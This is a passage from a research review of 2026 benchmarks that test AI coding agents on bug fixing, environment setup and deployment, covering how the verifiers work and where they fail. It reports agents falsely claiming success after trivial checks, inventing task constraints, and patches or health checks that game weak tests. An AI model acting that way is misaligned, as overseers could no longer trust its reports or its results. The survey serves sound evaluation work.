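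*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with a misleading prompt. The instructions specify that a function takes an `Element`, but the hidden test passes it a `Document`, so an agent can fail by following the instructions.

Low-coverage tests do the opposite and let incomplete work pass. In another task from Dan and colleagues, the agent has to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only how the cache handles errors. A version that never stores anything and always reports that it found nothing would pass. OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and OpenAI's agents named it in 4.1 percent. An audit that starts from failed runs, as the audit of Verified did, is likely to miss this flaw because the affected runs look successful.

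These problems are distinct from orchestration failures, but each can produce the same score of 0 or 1. An agent may edit the right file, run every visible test and stop after they all pass, then fail a hidden test for an unstated requirement. The resolve rate cannot distinguish this run from one in which the agent never tested its patch.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2: repairing the old tasks

Dan and colleagues, including one of Pro's original authors, released a repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. They used capable agents to find the flaws in two audits. In the first, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. In the second, they ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each in two harnesses, on every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags.

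The engineers could clarify instructions but could not rewrite tests to match them. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, checked each repair by writing code from the new instructions alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that code passed the hidden tests. A final review of all tasks led to many further changes. In total, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

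| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty verifier or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions that give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions that contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests that check too little or the wrong details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 affected tasks make up 66 percent of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from the first row, where many repairs only adjusted how the verifier runs tests and may not have changed any result. The rows closest to OpenAI's four kinds (missing requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests) add up to 190 tasks, or 26 percent.

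Many of the verifier's faults resemble agents' orchestration failures. In some large projects, the verifier ran all the tests when it needed only a few, and ran out of memory. In others, it started up to 128 test processes at once and crashed. Another fault resembles the stale binary in the `mean` example. Python saves compiled copies of source files and uses a file's size and timestamp to decide whether a copy is current. If an agent temporarily set its changes aside with Git and then restored them, the old compiled copy could still look current. The verifier would then test the code as it was before the fix.

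V2 also grades the patch in a fresh copy of the original container. The old verifier ran in the container the agent had just used, so a program or package the agent had altered could affect the result. Using a fresh copy prevents several ways of cheating, and it means an agent gets no credit for installing a missing package unless the patch makes the same change. During the run, the agent can contact only the model's server, so it can't copy the published fix from the web.

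In the main results, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4 percent of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 96.9 percent. The lowest-scoring of the 11 systems, which uses Claude Haiku 5.5, resolves 87.2 percent. Scores vary more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9 to 98.0 percent. Dan and colleagues also compared harnesses and found that the choice of harness had little effect on accuracy for two of the three models they tried.

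The repairs explain some of these high scores. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were solved by no system in the earlier audit, and 15 of those 18 are now solved by every leading system. This supports the view that the agents' work was often better than their scores suggested. But clearer instructions also leave the agent less to discover, and the models may have memorised the published fixes, which predate them. Claude Opus 5 may have a further small advantage because the audit used its failures to find broken tasks, so flaws that affected only other models were less likely to be noticed.

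### ExpertCrowd-SWE: writing new tasks

Other researchers use new tasks that have no published solution. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by 17 engineers from the freelance network Toptal. The engineers proposed changes to code they knew well, mostly recent versions of public projects, and wrote their own solutions. The tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages. The median request is 148 words long, but its reference solution changes 471 lines. To limit contamination, Vrdoljak and colleagues have kept 76 tasks private and compared all 100 with tasks from 93 public datasets.

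The verifier gives partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria, typically about ten, with weights that add up to 1. Some are "blockers", essential properties that limit the total if the patch lacks them. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as a rule against changing the project's own tests. If cᵢ is the score on a criterion, wᵢ its weight and κ the task's limit for a failed blocker, then a run scores

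- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and κ, if a blocker fails;
- Σwᵢcᵢ, otherwise.

A patch that meets criteria worth 0.8 but misses a blocker with a limit of 0.6 scores 0.6. If the agent also edited the project's tests and the task has a gate against this, the patch scores 0.

Vrdoljak and colleagues test the verifier before using it. On every task, the reference solution must score 1, while the untouched code and a patch that adds only a comment must both score 0. These checks would not catch a test like the one for `get_annotation`, because the reference solution uses the expected name. Some tasks therefore have additional control patches. In 35 tasks, the verifier must also accept a different valid solution, which guards against overly strict tests, but most tasks lack this control. In 42 it must give a low score to a lazy attempt, and in 30 it must reject a patch that cheats,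 for example by handling only the inputs in the tests. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit of the grading but have not yet carried it out.

Each of seven models attempted each task five times. The results for the leading four were:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
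| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

The difference between the top two averages is not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. τ-bench's pass^k measure would also show this difference. These scores are far below those on Pro V2, partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found difficult. The averages are also hard to compare with a resolve rate because they include partial credit. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 earned two thirds of the available credit but completed the task in only about a quarter of its attempts.

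The scores are weak evidence of how well the agents organised their work. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, but within each model the number of steps had almost no relation to the score. Vrdoljak and colleagues also discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent can hit even a generous limit because it organised its work badly, and this rule removes such failures from the results. DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, counts timeouts as failures, according to Epoch AI.

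Other new benchmarks change the grading or the instructions. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria, and a patch that misses an essential one scores 0. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* replaces Pro's detailed requirements with short, realistic messages. An agent follows expert-designed recipes to write tests that suit each submitted solution, so a solution doesn't necessarily fail for using an unexpected function name.

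Bug tasks in Senior SWE-Bench also require more coordination, since the agent may have to start services and study the running program to find the cause. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the container already has the compilers and packages the project needs, and the prompt includes instructions for starting any database or other service the tests use.

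## Getting an unfamiliar repository to build and run

SWE-bench agents start in a container where the project is already installed and built. Other benchmarks make this setup the task, giving the agent the source code and a nearly empty machine on which it must install whatever the project needs to run. The agent seldom has to write much new code, so a failed run is better evidence than a failed bug fix that it has trouble ordering steps, keeping track of system state or using feedback.

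### From a bare system to a running test suite

In *EnvPilot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built AES-Bench to test their own setup agent. The benchmark has 112 setup tasks in nine programming languages. Each task starts in a container with Ubuntu Linux, Git and a copy of the code at a fixed commit. The agent has 50 turns to get the project's tests running.

Chen and colleagues describe two attempts to set up Nuxt, a framework for building websites. The agent had to deal with four obstacles:

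| Obstacle | Symptom | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser | The commands that install Nuxt's dependencies fail | Install Node.js |
| Ubuntu's package manager supplies Node.js 12, but Nuxt needs version 20 | The installation succeeds with the wrong version | Use nvm, a program that manages Node.js versions, to get version 20 |
| The repository contains several packages that need building first | The tests stop because a module is missing | Run `pnpm build` before the tests |
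| The tests need a browser | The tests report missing browser files | Run `pnpm exec playwright install` |

The first agent installed Node.js 12 and tried to fix the missing module by force-reinstalling the dependencies and resetting the repository's files. Neither step could work because only the build creates that module, and the agent repeated such repairs until the attempt failed. A second agent had notes from earlier setup runs, including advice to build this kind of repository before testing it, and it got the tests running. Some of its notes were specific to Nuxt, such as the required Node.js version, so it had less to discover.

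Even a correct installation can leave the system in the wrong state. In another run on Nuxt, the agent installed the package manager pnpm but did not reload the shell settings that specify where to find it, so later commands failed as if pnpm were absent.

A wrong choice may also cause no trouble until much later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, a data catalogue. The agent's seventh command installed Node.js 17 without an error, but that version lacks an old hashing method that DataHub's web interface needs. The failure appeared at command 14, so undoing the latest command would not have helped. Li and colleagues' own agent divides the setup into stages, saves the container after each one, and can return to the stage that introduced the fault.

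The most common obstacle depends on the projects. Li and colleagues classified 904 failed runs from four setup benchmarks, mostly on Python projects. Missing or incomplete dependencies caused 46 percent of the failures, and conflicts between dependencies caused another 18 percent. Chen and colleagues used a more varied set of languages, and 15 of the 25 failures in their agent's best trial came from the wrong version of a compiler or language, or from an environment that the agent had not activated properly.

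### What counts as a working setup

Setup benchmarks differ in how much of a project they run to check that setup succeeded. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) checks Python projects without running their code. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) runs one fixed command per task, and *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) runs an experiment from a research paper.

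| Benchmark | Size | A setup passes if | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench | 994 repositories | The setup script exits normally and no Python import is missing, or the Java or Kotlin project builds | Faults that appear only when the program runs |
| SetupBench | 93 tasks | A fixed command prints "Setup successful" | Any feature the command does not use |
| AES-Bench | 112 tasks | The project's own tests run to the end, even if some fail | Wrong package versions that make tests fail |
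| DeployBench | 51 tasks | A shortened experiment produces the expected outputs | Other experiments, or the same one at full length |

EnvBench shows that a setup script can exit normally and still leave imports missing. The agent writes the script, and the verifier runs it in a fresh container. With GPT-4o in the best of three harnesses, 94 percent of the scripts for the 329 Python projects exited normally, but only 6.7 percent also left no missing imports. On the 665 Java and Kotlin projects, 29.5 percent of setups passed the build check. These scores are now out of date, and the projects were deliberately difficult, since Eliseeva and colleagues had removed every project that a simple fixed script could set up.

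The import check uses a program called pyright to find Python packages that the code imports but the system lacks. Because pyright doesn't execute the imports, it could miss a fault like one that Li and colleagues describe, where a project had the Python package `sounddevice` but importing it failed because the system lacked the audio library that the package needs. The check can also reject good setup scripts. Two professional Python developers who co-wrote EnvBench wrote scripts for 30 of the projects. All 30 scripts exited normally, but only 20 passed. The causes included obsolete modules left in the code and imports that Python resolves only at run time.

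*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) retested 100 of the Python projects under a rule that the tests and documented commands must run without failures caused by the setup. To check this, one agent looks for faults and a second reruns commands to confirm them. The paper's own setup agent passed on 92 percent of the projects, 19 percentage points more than Claude Code with the same model. Better models probably explain part of the rise since EnvBench's first results, but the new rule also excuses missing optional packages and bugs in the project itself, and *SetupX* used only projects with tests.

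SetupBench's fixed commands test the running system. For the database Apache Cassandra, the agent has to start a server, and the command checks the server's status. This check would detect a server that never started, but not a missing package that only the project's tests use. Of the 93 tasks, 54 involve setting up a repository, and the others include resolving dependency conflicts and preparing databases. In early results on the 54 repository tasks, the OpenHands harness passed 46 percent with GPT-4.1 and 57 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

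Li and colleagues report 90.7 percent on the same tasks with GPT-5.4, but they count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Individual rounds scored between 69 and 76 percent, and the agent succeeded in all three attempts on only 25 of the 54 tasks, or 46 percent. The 90.7 percent figure is pass@3, while the 46 percent figure is the stricter pass^3, the kind of measure τ-bench uses.

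The final command also shows little about how the agent worked. Arora and colleagues found that 38 to 89 percent of agents' actions were unnecessary compared with efficient human behaviour. Common failures included leaving development tools incomplete, inventing task constraints, and making changes that did not persist for the next person.

To measure how much lost changes can matter, Li and colleagues turned off the step in which their agent copies each successful repair back into its setup script. The agent still completed all its stages on 67 percent of the SetupBench repository tasks, but the resulting script worked in a clean container on only 37 percent and passed the benchmark's own check on 26 percent. A verifier that inspects only the agent's live container would not detect that a repair was missing from the script. EnvBench would detect this because its verifier starts afresh.

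AES-Bench accepts failing tests because many projects have bugs of their own. A language model judges whether the tests finished and whether any errors came from the environment. Accepting failures makes some setup faults hard to detect. If the agent installs a library version that returns slightly different results, a test can fail just as it would from a bug in the project. ExecutionAgent-Bench, an earlier set of 50 projects, guards against this by comparing the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests with the expected ones.

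Chen and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with people's on 460 runs. The verdicts matched on 451, and the judge wrongly passed only two. But the people applied the same rule as the judge, so this comparison does not test whether the rule is strict enough. With an older DeepSeek model, from March 2025, the general coding agent SWE-agent passed 62.5 percent of the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agent, which adds notes from past runs to SWE-agent, passed 75 percent with the same model.

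### Deciding when the setup is finished

DeployBench leaves the agent to work out what test would be sufficient. The agent gets a research paper, the paper's code, a blank cloud machine and 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. The 51 tasks come from papers published between 2008 and 2025. Twenty-two require the agent to install GPU drivers, and five require it to build and start a custom Linux kernel. The agent does not see the verifier, which first checks for general problems such as crashes and missing packages, then checks the outputs of one experiment.

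All five models ran in OpenHands. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51 percent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 27 percent, Grok 4.20 12 percent and GPT-5.4 Mini 8 percent. These scores are from early 2026 and don't show the current limit, since newer models have replaced several of these. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 passed the general check and failed only the check specific to the paper.

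This happened with AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. When the verifier ran the paper's training program with 64 examples and three training steps, the program crashed because the agent had never installed `huggingface_hub`, which it needed. The agent's test covered too little of the project to catch the missing package.

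In 102 of the failed runs, the agent chose to stop before reaching a time or step limit, and in 60 of those it reported success. Some agents had checked their work only by importing a package or displaying a help message. The three strongest models had run a meaningful check in all 32 of their failed runs that ended this way, but they had tested the wrong part of the project or used a weaker test than the verifier. Requiring agents to run a test before stopping would therefore not be enough.

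After a failed command, agents read logs or changed the command 53 percent of the time in successful runs and 36 percent in failed runs. In failed runs, they more often waited or tried the same thing again. Wang and colleagues assigned these labels with keyword rules, so the percentages are rough. They are consistent, though, with Zhao and colleagues' finding that successful agents respond more often to signs of error.

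Some DeployBench failures are mainly coding failures. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, relies on features since removed from one of its libraries. GPT-5.4 Mini made simple substitutions, could not complete the build and correctly reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file, edited eight other files and passed.

### Running outside tools on a project

Developers often run analysis tools, which are separate programs that look for bugs in their code. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) tests whether agents can set up and run these tools. Its benchmark, AnalysisBench, has 35 tasks, each pairing one of seven tools with one of ten C, C++ or Java projects. The agent has to install the tool, prepare the project in a form the tool can use, run the analysis and produce evidence that it worked.

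One of the tools, AFL++, is a fuzzer, which runs a program on many altered inputs to look for crashes. Another, KLEE, is a symbolic executor, which treats inputs as unknown values and works out which values would lead the program down different paths. KLEE needs the project in an intermediate format called LLVM bitcode, so an ordinary build isn't enough. In one run on the network scanner masscan, the agent spent 14 of its 29 cycles resolving dependencies. It then chose a function that reads internet addresses, compiled it to bitcode and got KLEE to generate tests for it.

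Bouzenia and colleagues compared the agents' claims of success with a manual check of the outputs. The averages below cover four models:

| Agent | Claimed success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 78% | 10% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 97% | 37% |
| ExecutionAgent | 57% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 91% | 79% |

The claims come from three runs of each task and the verified results from only one, so ExecutionAgent's claims were not necessarily all correct, even though its claimed and verified figures are equal. The best combination was Gemini 3 Flash with AnalysisAgent, which Bouzenia and colleagues designed for these tasks, and it succeeded on 33 of 35. When agents falsely claimed success, they had typically only displayed the tool's version or analyzed a toy program instead of the project.

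An agent can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a success. Mini-SWE-Agent tried to install packages and run an analysis of curl, a program for transferring data, at the same time. Competing installations blocked each other, which used up 17 of 25 cycles. The analysis eventually produced three valid warnings, but an outdated status message led the agent to think that its environment had failed, and it never recognised the result.

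Bouzenia and colleagues examined 182 failed runs. In 73 of them the agent misused the analysis tool, and in 67 it failed to build the environment, install the tool or compile the project. A run could belong to both groups. The first group includes runs in which the agent installed KLEE correctly but could not produce bitcode, a problem that a benchmark of ordinary project setup would not reveal.

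AnalysisAgent tries to prevent such failures by controlling the order of work. It handles the container, the tool, the project and the analysis in separate stages, shortens long logs, and uses a second model call to check the evidence before it stops. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 89 percent of 35 tasks. It solved 60 percent without the stages, 51 percent with unshortened logs, and 69 percent without the final check. Each version ran only once, but even the smallest drop was seven tasks.

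Even a verified success may involve only a very shallow analysis. AFL++ typically reached only 0.44 percent of a project's code, because the instructions limited the final analysis to 30 to 180 seconds. Longer runs with the same setups found previously unknown defects in two projects, which is good evidence that those setups worked.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

A pass rate does not show whether an agent failed to notice a problem or noticed it but could not fix it. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by planting known errors in the setup instructions in projects' README files. Its benchmark, EnConda-Bench, contains 4,201 altered README files from 323 repositories, with 9,471 errors in total.

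Language models wrote the errors, which include wrong commands, missing files, incompatible versions and steps in the wrong order, such as installing packages before creating the environment they belong in. Kuang and colleagues had a weaker model follow the altered instructions and discarded errors that did not stop the setup. The same model then screened the remaining errors, and human reviewers checked those that passed.

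The agent must identify each error's type, describe it, suggest a fix and write a working setup script. Kuang and colleagues score the error types with F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported errors that are correct, and recall R, the share of planted errors that the agent finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model judges the descriptions and fixes, and the script passes if the environment builds and the tests run successfully. The results for Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, were:

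| Harness | Error type (F1) | Correct descriptions | Correct fixes | Working setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one reply | 50.8% | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| SWE-agent | 58.2% | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenHands | 60.1% | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 60.6% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

OpenHands and Repo2Run, a harness designed for environment setup, were about equally good at describing errors. Repo2Run was much better at suggesting fixes and produced more than twice as many working setups. A pass rate alone could not have shown that they differed mainly in repair.

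High recall can also exaggerate how well a model notices errors. Without a harness, GPT-4.1 found 91 percent of the planted error types, but only a third of the errors it reported were correct. It produced a working setup in 1.5 percent of cases. Across models, wrong commands were easier to identify than wrong file paths, which often can't be spotted without knowledge of the whole repository.

Kuang and colleagues attribute the low pass rates to agents' difficulty in acting on feedback. In some runs, the agent suggested the right fix but left it out of the final script, or introduced a new error while repairing others. Much of the remaining gap may also come from the number of errors in each README, which averages 2.25, since a single unrepaired error can stop the setup. If Repo2Run fixed each error independently 47.3 percent of the time, it would fix both errors in a two-error file about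 22 percent of the time, close to its actual pass rate of 22.9 percent.

The diagnosis scores also reward one way of working. An agent that ignored the README and got the right commands from the project's configuration files could produce a working setup yet score poorly because it never identified the planted errors.

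## From build to deployment: DevOps-Gym, ABC-Bench and FDE-Bench

A setup benchmark ends once a project runs on the agent's machine. Developers also have to release the program, monitor it and repair it when it fails. DevOps combines building software with this operational work, and three benchmarks from 2026 test agents on parts of it.

### DevOps-Gym: four stages and a chain

*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from more than 30 Java and Go projects. Large companies use both languages widely, and the languages' build systems are standardised but not trivial. The benchmark tests four stages of DevOps separately and adds a small set of tasks that chain all four.

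| Stage | Tasks | The agent's job | Condition for success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and configuration | 54 | Fix a broken build or write a new build setup | The build runs without errors, and any new setup passes its own tests | 51.9% |
| Monitoring | 34 | Watch a running program and name its fault | The type of fault is correct | 20.6% |
| Repair | 310 | Fix a bug from a description | The hidden tests pass | 23.9% |
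| Test writing | 310 | Write tests for the same bugs | A test fails on the faulty code, and all tests pass on the fixed code | 13.9% |
| Chain | 18 | Do all four in order | Every stage succeeds | 0% |

Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result at each separate stage, tying with another harness on repair. Because that model is from 2025, the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

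The build tasks include moving a Java project from the build tool Maven to Gradle. In another task, the agent had to configure releases of the web server Caddy for several operating systems. Its configuration had valid syntax but lacked settings that Caddy needs for a proper build. Tang and colleagues attribute 37 percent of build failures to gaps in the model's knowledge, 33 percent to limits of the tools and environment, such as the lack of a program to check configuration files, and 23 percent to poor planning. In the planning failures, the agent typically fixed one error, then lost track of the others or stopped too early.

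Monitoring requires the agent to collect feedback over time. A test suite gives a result when the agent runs it, but a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, appears only as a trend over several minutes. The agent has to decide what to measure, how often and for how long, without seeing the source code. In 37 percent of the failures, it took single readings instead of measuring continuously. It answered without completing the diagnosis in 26 percent, measured too rarely to catch short-lived faults in 11 percent, and misinterpreted good measurements in the remaining 26 percent.

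In one run, the agent correctly set up separate logs of processor use, memory and open files. After it opened the processor log, the conversation exceeded the model's context limit, and the harness replaced the earlier messages with a summary. The agent concluded from the summary that processor use was the fault. It never opened the other two logs, which were still on disk.

The best monitoring score, 20.6 percent (7 correct answers out of 34), is close to what random guessing would achieve. The prompt lists five types of fault, and the verifier checks only which one the agent names. An agent that picked one at random would be right about 20 percent of the time, or 17 percent if "no fault" counts as a sixth option, since some of the programs are healthy.

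DevOps-Gym's repair tasks follow the SWE-bench format. The same model, run in the OpenHands harness, resolved 70.4 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified but only 23.9 percent of these. Tang and colleagues suggest that contamination raised the SWE-bench score and that compilation and dependencies make Java and Go tasks harder. To limit contamination in DevOps-Gym, they excluded projects whose files the models could often complete from memory. They also removed the version history so that agents could not look up the fix. The comparison does not show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

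### What zero successes on the chain can show

A chained task begins with a deliberately broken build. The agent must fix the build, run the program, find a hidden performance fault, correct the code, rebuild the program and write a test that would catch the fault if it returned. Neither Claude 4 Sonnet nor GPT-5 mini completed all four stages of any task. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents cannot carry information between stages and plan across them.

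The stage scores alone would lead one to expect almost the same result. If the stages were independent, the best agent's chance of completing all four would be the product of its separate success rates:

0.5185 × 0.2056 × 0.2387 × 0.1387 ≈ 0.0035

The predicted success rate is 0.35 percent, or one success in about 280 tasks. The observed rate was zero, but an agent with the predicted rate would have a 94 percent chance of failing all 18 tasks. Zero successes would begin to count against the prediction only after about 850 tasks.

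Eighteen failures in a row show that the agent is unreliable, since an agent that completed half of all chains would almost never fail that many. If the true success rate is q, the chance of 18 failures is (1 − q)¹⁸, which drops below 5 percent only when q exceeds about 15 percent. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 15 percent. The overview lists 18 chained tasks, but the introduction and the detailed results report 14. With 14 failures, the upper limit rises to about 19 percent.

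The detailed results also score each stage within the chain, including stages that follow a failure. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they show no obvious loss from chaining:

| Stage | Separate tasks | Within the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Build and configuration | 52% | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Monitoring | 21% | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Repair | 24% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Test writing | 14% | 2 of 14 (14%) |

This comparison is rough because the tasks in the two columns differ, and the harness may too. Multiplying the rates within the chain gives 0.7 percent, which again predicts no successes in 14 tasks.

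The same results are a direct but very small test of whether agents used their diagnoses when they repaired the code. Across both models, agents successfully repaired the code in 1 of 8 runs with a correct diagnosis and 3 of 20 with a wrong one. These rates are nearly equal, so there is no sign that a correct diagnosis helped. Tang and colleagues attribute the repairs that followed wrong diagnoses to coincidence, since different performance faults can look alike in the code.

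The same 18 tasks could be more informative with a stronger agent. If the agent succeeded at each stage 90 percent of the time and the stages were independent, we would expect it to complete about 12 chains. Completing only four or five would be good evidence that some failures came from moving between stages.

### ABC-Bench: code that has to run as a service

Each task in *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines coding and deployment. The benchmark has 224 tasks from 127 open-source backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote tests for some of the requests each backend handles, then removed the code that handles those requests. Yang and colleagues kept a task only if the tests passed on the original code and failed after the removal.

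The agent being tested has to write the missing code. In 92 of the tasks, it must also write a Dockerfile, a list of instructions that the program Docker follows to package software to run in a container. In the other 132, the environment is already set up.

One task uses a publishing application written in Java. The agent has to restore the functions for adding, listing and deleting comments, and make sure only a comment's author can delete it. It then has to write a Dockerfile that installs the dependencies and starts the application. The verifier uses these files to build and start the service in a separate container, then sends it web requests. As in EnvBench, anything the agent installed by hand but left out of its files will be missing, so the task can fail even if the comment code is correct.

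At publication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 63.2 percent, averaged over three attempts per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 50.1 percent and GPT-5 scored 49.4 percent. For the 92 tasks with a Dockerfile, Yang and colleagues also report how often the service started and how often the started services passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 78 percent on the first measure and 80 percent on the second:

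0.78 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

This product gives the overall success rate on those tasks without assuming independence, because the second figure counts only services that started.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 started fewer than half of the services, but more than 80 percent of the started ones passed. More than half of their attempts therefore failed before the verifier could test the code, and fewer than a tenth failed the tests. A reader who saw only the final score could have concluded that these models were weak programmers. However, their high pass rates may overstate their coding ability, because the services they started may have been the easier ones.

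Models that took more turns tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.87 across the models tested. The strongest model averaged more than 60 turns and one of the weakest about 10. This fits the idea that deployment takes repeated testing and correction, but it does not show that a weak model would improve if it took more turns.

As in SWE-bench, the tests may reject valid solutions that differ from the original code. Sending requests to a newly started service also does little to test whether its data would survive a restart.

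### FDE-Bench: rebuilding the deployment

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, hold the application code fixed and have the agent write or repair only the files that deploy it. FDE stands for forward-deployed engineering, the work of getting software running for a particular customer. The benchmark has 136 tasks:

- 37 use a single Docker container.
- 43 use Compose, which starts several connected containers from one configuration file.
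- 56 use Kubernetes, which keeps a chosen number of copies of each service running and replaces those that fail.

In 70 tasks the agent repairs a broken configuration, and in 66 it has to create one.

One Compose task involves an inventory service for a parts depot. The agent has to connect the service to a database and to Prometheus, a program that collects measurements. The customer's requirements include the following:

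- The service reports that it is ready only while it can reach the parts catalogue.
- A part that someone adds is still there after the database container is replaced.
- The database refuses a wrong password, and the correct one does not appear in plain text.
- Prometheus can report how many requests the service has received.

The agent chooses how to meet these requirements, but the order matters. For example, the database needs its tables before the first request arrives.

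The agent can build and test the deployment during the run, but the verifier grades a fresh copy. It deletes the running environment and rebuilds everything from the original application and the configuration files the agent submitted. Ding and colleagues call this replay. It discards containers the agent started by hand, settings it changed only in the running system, and any changes to the application code. The task description includes a warning about this.

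The hidden checks have four layers. The build check b covers whether the containers build. Readiness, r, requires the services to start and remain stable for a set period. Behaviour, e, covers whether they respond correctly, and conformance, c, covers other requirements, such as the number of copies and the handling of passwords. Each layer is worth 1 if all its checks pass and 0 otherwise. The score is

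s = 0.25(b + br + bre + brc)

A deployment that builds but never becomes ready scores 0.25. One that becomes ready and meets the conformance rules but answers a request wrongly scores 0.75. Only a deployment that scores 1 counts as resolved.

The later layers are necessary because an agent can make a service look ready when it isn't. To test the grading, Ding and colleagues submitted a meaningless health check. It passed the readiness layer but failed later checks and resolved no tasks.

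Before releasing a task, Ding and colleagues also required a reference solution to pass and three simple programs to fail. One program did nothing, another started a generic server, and the third copied the specification into configuration files without reading the application. That program had fully solved the pilot tasks because their specifications revealed 58 of the 61 values used in the hidden checks. Ding and colleagues rewrote the specifications and discarded the pilot results.

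Seven models attempted each task once with the same harness. Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved 75.0 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 72.8 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last with 52.9 percent. The difference between the top two is not statistically significant. Of the 952 runs, 313 failed:

| Where the run first failed | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 52 | 17% |
| Readiness | 110 | 35% |
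| Behaviour | 97 | 31% |
| Conformance | 54 | 17% |

A verifier that checked only the build would have passed 261 of these 313 runs.

Agents also misjudged when to stop. In 203 of the failed runs, the agent submitted its work as finished. In 226 other runs, the agent reached a limit on steps or time, and in 123 of those its files already met every requirement. Some of these agents may have been making useful final checks, but others may not have recognised that they were done. Because replay grades only the files, these 123 runs count the same towards the resolve rate as runs in which the agent stopped promptly.

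Models resolved 82 percent of the repair tasks on average but 51 percent of the tasks that required a new configuration. An agent repairing a broken configuration already has most of the structure and often an error message to follow, which may explain the gap. But the two groups contain different tasks, so the repair tasks may be easier for other reasons.

Agents could do more in 2026 than the seven models did. In a separate trial on 12 tasks, Claude Opus 5 resolved 11. Its one failure involved a step that the task description left out. The verifier built the image (the packaged application), then tried to download it from a registry (an online store of images) and could not find it there. Claude Sonnet 5 failed the same task in the same way, although three other models resolved it.

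### Reproducible tasks and live systems

DevOps-Gym leaves out CI services and infrastructure management. According to Tang and colleagues, these depend on cloud services, Kubernetes clusters and other external systems that can change, which makes it hard to create tasks and grade them consistently. If a cloud company changed a default setting between two evaluations, an agent could fail a task it had previously passed, and researchers could wrongly blame the agent.

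Leaving these systems out also removes some of the hardest coordination. An agent that deploys to a cloud service has to keep checking until the new version is running. A hosted CI service may report a failure from a machine that the agent cannot inspect. Permissions or limits in one system can block a step in another. With a managed Kubernetes service, for instance, a new container may fail to start because the cloud network has run out of addresses, and the agent has to examine both Kubernetes and the network to find the cause.

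FDE-Bench controls part of this work by running Kubernetes on its own computers, in single-node clusters with fixed software versions. The agent has to deal with real start-up delays, failed containers and connections between services, but no cloud company can change the cluster during the evaluation. The benchmark does not cover the tools that set up cloud infrastructure, and it uses no real credentials or external services. Because each cluster has only one node, it also cannot test what happens when the connection between two machines fails.

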